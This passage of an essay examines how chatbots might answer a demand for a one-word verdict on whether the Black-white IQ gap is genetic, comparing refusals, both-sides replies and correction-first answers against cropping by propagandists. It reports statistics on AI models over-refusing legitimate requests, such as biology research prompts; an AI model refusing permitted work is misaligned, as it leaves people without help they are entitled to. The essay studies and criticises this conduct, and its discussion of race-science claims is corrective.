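A full answer that corrects the question's mistakes is the most useful response for someone who wants to understand. The user learns which parts of the hereditarian argument are true and where it fails, and doesn't have to take the conclusion on trust.

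The model can also answer the question but ignore the demand for a single word, as the published instructions for Grok and Claude allow in some cases. The user loses very little, since the answer can still be one sentence long.

| Reply | Accuracy | Sincere users | Cropping | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Nothing false, but the claim goes unanswered | Learn nothing | The refusal itself becomes the post | Fair only if the model refuses the opposite question too |
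| Bare answer | Poor when no single word is accurate | Get speed without reasons | Nothing left to remove | Depends on using the same standard for both sides' claims |
| Both sides | Poor when one side has much better evidence | Learn the positions, but not which one holds up | Either half works as a quote | Looks fair, but favours the side with weaker evidence |
| Full answer with corrections | Good | Best, if they read it | Depends on what comes first | Fair if both sides get corrections |
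| Decline only the format | Good | Good, with some annoyance | Good if the answer comes before the explanation | Fair if both sides' demands get the same treatment |

A model can easily fail the test of equal treatment without anybody noticing. For example, another user might demand a one-word answer on whether racism causes the whole IQ gap. Nobody has shown that either, because researchers can't yet separate all the possible causes. A model that qualifies its answer to the hereditarian but says "Yes" to this user is applying two standards. It may also give the hereditarian a fair complaint, with screenshots of the two answers as evidence.

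OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) sets a sensible standard. A model may match the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts should stay the same whatever the question's slant. OpenAI tested its models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions. Charged questions made them less objective, and liberal ones had the largest effect. OpenAI graded its own models, with another of its models as the judge, but the result suggests that developers should test the question about racism at least as thoroughly as the one about genes.

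### What happens when models refuse

Some models now refuse very few harmless questions. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5.1 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Without a system prompt, the model refused none of them. On claude.ai, where the system prompt adds safety instructions, it refused 0.34 percent, compared with 1.54 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, an earlier model.

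In biology, by contrast, *RefusalBench* (2026) found three models that refused more than half of a set of prompts written to be legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused harmless prompts slightly more often (57.9 percent) than borderline ones (51.9 percent).

Anthropic had a related problem with Claude Fable 5, which switched to a weaker model whenever its biology safeguards triggered. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update to reduce false alarms cut these switches by about 85 percent in the company's tests. This suggests that most of the switches were probably false alarms, much like the alarms from the invented detector.

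A company might reasonably accept many false alarms to stop somebody from making a biological weapon. A misleading screenshot does much less harm, and refusing to answer doesn't remove the material, because race-science papers are easy to find online. The biology results show what goes wrong when developers worry mainly about the worst user, and developers shouldn't aim for similar results on questions about IQ.

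People dislike refusals, though some kinds bother them more than others. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 Americans rated 3,840 chatbot responses. Each participant received a neutral-sounding question and an invented motive for asking it. For example, a person asking for classic jokes might want them for a coffee-table book, or might want to reuse them in a way that would offend people. The chatbot then refused flatly, refused with a reason, offered something related, gave a vague partial answer or answered in full.

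Flat refusals got the worst reactions. Partial answers lowered participants' opinions of the response less than half as much, and the other two kinds of refusal fell in between. The assigned motive made little difference overall. Participants preferred full answers even when their motive was malicious, so satisfaction is a poor guide to what a model should do.

Zheng and colleagues recommend partial answers, but their version would be a bad way to handle race and IQ. They define a partial answer as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, without openly refusing anything. That is harmless when the question is about jokes, but on the IQ gap it leaves out the details that would correct the user and hides that the model is holding something back. People's preference for some real information over none does seem to apply here. Even this goes beyond what the study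 tested, because the participants were acting out motives in single exchanges and none of them was trying to win an argument online.

### Forbidden speeches

Far-right users told each other that chatbot refusals proved somebody was hiding the truth. This claim might appeal to other people too, because people want a freedom more when they feel that someone is taking it away. Psychologists call this reactance.

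In *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change* (1975), Worchel, Arnold and Baker told 194 psychology students at the University of North Carolina that they would hear a recorded speech. The speech argued either that police should never be allowed on university campuses, which most of the students disagreed with, or that mixed dormitories were good for university life, which most agreed with. The experimenter then said that a group had blocked the recording. Some students were told that it was the campus YM-YWCA, which they liked, and others that it was the John Birch Society, a right-wing group they disliked. Half were also told that the group had just finished a two-year study of the subject, which made it seem more expert.

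None of the students heard the speech, but in seven of the eight combinations, those who knew it had been censored wanted to hear it more than those who knew of no censorship, and they generally moved towards its position. On the police question, where 1 meant agreement and 21 meant disagreement, the average was 16.4 without censorship, 12.4 when the YM-YWCA blocked the speech without claiming expertise, and around 11 when the John Birch Society blocked it.

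The exception came when a group that students liked and considered expert blocked a speech the students already disagreed with. They became less interested in hearing it, and their opinion barely changed.

If the same pattern holds for chatbots, a refusal does no harm with people who trust the company and its knowledge of genetics and already reject race science, but they needed the least help. It could backfire with people who distrust AI companies or haven't made up their minds. But the experiment was done on American students in the 1970s, with only six small groups in each condition, so it is weak evidence about chatbots. A chatbot's refusal is also less dramatic than a ban, since the user can open another website. The finding makes it plausible that refusals add to race science's appeal, but it doesn't measure how much.

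An earlier experiment by Worchel and Arnold, which Worchel and colleagues summarise, may be closer to what a good answer does. The experimenter told students that a group had tried to block the speech but that they would hear it anyway. Students who liked the group then became less interested in the speech and agreed with it less. When the speech wasn't being withheld, the objection of a group they respected seems to have counted against it. A model similarly objects without hiding anything when it states the hereditarian claim openly and then explains what is wrong with it.

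Sounding undecided isn't a safe alternative to refusing. A study by He and colleagues found that even inconclusive fact-checks significantly changed how much people trusted a headline. It also cites work suggesting that people may take a false claim to be true when it carries no warning label. That research was about news headlines, but answering "it's complicated" to a claim about race may also affect what the reader believes.

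### Safe completions

In August 2025 OpenAI described a way of training models that relies less on guessing the user's intent. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) start from a weakness in the older method, which trained models to either answer or refuse each prompt. They gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about setting off a firework material from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem but refused the one that sounded a little more suspicious. The model had reacted to the wording, although the information would have been equally dangerous either way.

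Safe-completion training teaches the model to choose between three kinds of response. It answers harmless requests directly. When the full details would be risky, it gives general information that stays within the safety rules. When it can't safely help at all, it declines, briefly says why and suggests something else. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response according to this formula:

reward = helpfulness × safety

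The helpfulness and safety scores each run from 0 to 1 and are multiplied together. To use invented numbers, a dangerous answer that does everything the user wanted scores 1 × 0 = 0. A safe but useless refusal might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a safe answer that helps with part of the problem might score 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model therefore learns to be as helpful as it can without breaking the rules. A refusal that includes an explanation and useful alternatives also scores higher than a flat refusal.

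Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear, about as safe otherwise, and more helpful throughout. In a separate comparison, human reviewers found GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, more helpful than o3 in 56 percent of cases and less helpful in 32 percent. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so this training can't explain the whole difference. GPT-5's unsafe answers were usually less harmful than o3's.

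OpenAI still gives some weight to intent. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should politely refuse to give even information it would normally provide. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a later proposal, also keeps the line between answering and refusing but aims to make refusals more explanatory and constructive.

The test prompts included some hate speech, but more than half concerned illegal activity, where a general answer is usually safer than a detailed one. For race and IQ, the detailed answer is often safer. A propagandist would happily post the general summary "IQ is heritable and average scores differ between groups." Details about what heritability measures make the answer hard to misuse. A model that learned from bomb-making questions to leave out specifics could therefore produce answers that work well as propaganda captions.

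Judging the answer is more useful than judging the person asking. OpenAI's method scores the whole reply, but people often share only part of it, so a developer could also score the first sentence by itself. Scoring every sentence this way would make the answer unreadable, because each one would need its own caveats.

Refusal still makes sense when the user asks for help with the deception itself. Suppose a user gets an accurate answer and then writes, "Take out the caveats so I can post it as proof." The model can decline without withdrawing the answer. Similarly, Anthropic reports that in its tests of influence operations, Claude helped with a campaign's legitimate messaging but wouldn't produce the posting schedule and invented account histories that would have made the campaign's accounts look independent.

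### One word on the IQ gap

Now suppose a user writes, "Is the Black-white IQ gap genetic? One word only." The model doesn't know who is asking.

"Yes" would be wrong, because nobody has shown a genetic contribution. "No" would be much less useful to a racist, but it would imply that somebody has ruled out any such contribution, and nobody has. "Unproven" is probably the best single word, but people also use it for things they strongly suspect, so a racist could easily post it under the caption "Even the AI can't deny it."

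The table gives four short replies longer than one word. In each case, the user keeps the first sentence and crops out the second.

| Type of reply | First sentence, which the user keeps | Second sentence, which the user crops out | Caption a propagandist could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't discuss race and intelligence." | "I can explain how IQ tests work instead." | "They won't let it answer." |
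| Both sides | "Some researchers think genes cause much of the gap, while others think the environment does." | "The usual arguments for a genetic cause don't work." | "Even the AI says the science is split." |
| Facts, then correction | "IQ is heritable, and Black and white Americans have different average scores." | "Neither fact shows that genes cause the gap, because heritability describes variation within a group." | "Even the AI admits it." |
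| Correction first | "Nobody has shown that genes cause the gap between Black and white Americans' average IQ scores, and the heritability of IQ within each group can't show it." | "One word would mislead you, because 'yes' has no good evidence behind it and 'no' claims more than anyone has proved." | "The AI won't say no." |

The third reply is accurate, and it is a good answer when read in full. But its correction is in the part a propagandist would cut, which leaves two true statements that many readers will combine into a false one. The both-sides reply has the same problem, and its first sentence also suggests that the two sides are evenly matched.

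After cropping, the fourth reply still contains the main thing the reader needs to know. Its caption is the weakest of the four, because anyone who reads the sentence under it will see that the evidence for a genetic cause is missing. The reply also gives the answer before explaining why it ignored the word limit. If the explanation came first, the sentence left after cropping would be "One word would mislead you," which looks evasive.

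A qualification can be easy to crop out even when it is in the same sentence as the claim. In the earlier invented reply that began "Yes to both, but", the qualification came after a comma, and everything before the comma could stand alone. In "Nobody has shown that genes cause the gap", the qualification is the subject and verb of the sentence. A user can still crop the screenshot to "genes cause the gap", but it will start mid-line with a lowercase letter, and some readers will wonder what came before.

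The same method works for numbers. The sentence about British teenagers lost its meaning when a user deleted the opening phrase, "Among British 16-year-olds of European ancestry". A model could instead write, "About 56 percent of the IQ differences among British 16-year-olds of European ancestry were associated with genetic differences between those same teenagers." This version has no opening phrase to delete, and if someone cuts the description of the group, "those same teenagers" no longer refers to anyone.

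The fourth reply can also be misused, because a determined user could skip the first sentence and post only "'no' claims more than anyone has proved". The model could prevent that by leaving those words out, but they are true, and they explain why it didn't simply answer "no". Removing them would make the reply less honest, so they should stay.

All of this is reasoning from examples. There seems to be no experiment that varies where the qualification appears in an answer and counts the misleading screenshots that result. It would be fairly cheap to run, and researchers could show readers the cropped versions and ask what they think the chatbot said about the cause of the gap.

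### Is adding context lecturing?

Many people are sick of chatbots that moralise, and with reason. A user who asks about IQ and gets a paragraph about the importance of sensitivity hasn't had the question answered. Anthropic noted that Claude Opus 4.8 tended towards "over-elaborate refusals" in tests. OpenAI counts it as political bias when a model dismisses a user's viewpoint in ways that go beyond disagreeing about facts, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.

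But that objection is to comments about the user or the topic, while the correction in the fourth reply says what the evidence shows. One way to tell the difference is to imagine that a statistician who had never read any genetics asked the same question. The model would still need to mention that heritability within groups doesn't explain a gap between them, because the answer would be misleading without it. It would have no reason to mention that the subject has a painful history unless the statistician asked.

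Research on reactance, people's resistance to persuasive pressure, supports keeping the tone light. *The Following Message Might Make You Mad* (2011) lists two established ways to reduce it: using softer language, and ending with a reminder that the choice is theirs. It also found that warning people in advance that a message might provoke them increased their reactance. These findings concern advertising and public-health campaigns, so applying them to chatbots is a guess. They suggest that a model shouldn't open with "This is a sensitive topic that people often misuse." It could end by naming a study the user can check, which leaves the judgement to them.

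Explanations can also make corrections more effective, besides protecting the model's reputation. He and colleagues cite several studies in which fact-checks worked better when they gave more detail or explained how the checkers had reached their verdict. A bare "Nobody has shown that" is shorter, but a reader who has seen a convincing hereditarian chart will want to know why the chart isn't enough.

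### Does the honest user pay for it?

In the illustrative case, 9,800 of the 10,000 people asking aren't propagandists, and it would be unfair to give them a worse answer because of the other 200. This is the better of the two objections, and it means a model shouldn't hide the heritability of IQ or the existence of the gap because somebody might quote them. Honest users would get a less accurate picture, and those who later found the facts on a race-science website might conclude that the website was more truthful than the chatbot.

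Moving the correction to the front hardly inconveniences sincere people, though. Many of them also read only the first sentence, so they benefit when it contains the main point. The first sentence of the fourth reply is no longer than the entire third reply, yet it mentions both the gap and the heritability of IQ. The rest of the fourth reply only explains why the model ignored the word limit.

The interests of the user and of later readers sometimes conflict. Someone who knows the genetics well may find the fourth reply slow. A student preparing for a debate may need the strongest case for hereditarianism, and interrupting every sentence with a rebuttal would fail that student. The model can instead write the case in full and keep attributing it to its proponents: "Jensen argued that the environmental difference would have to be implausibly large." To pass that sentence off as the chatbot's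 opinion, someone would have to cut out Jensen's name.
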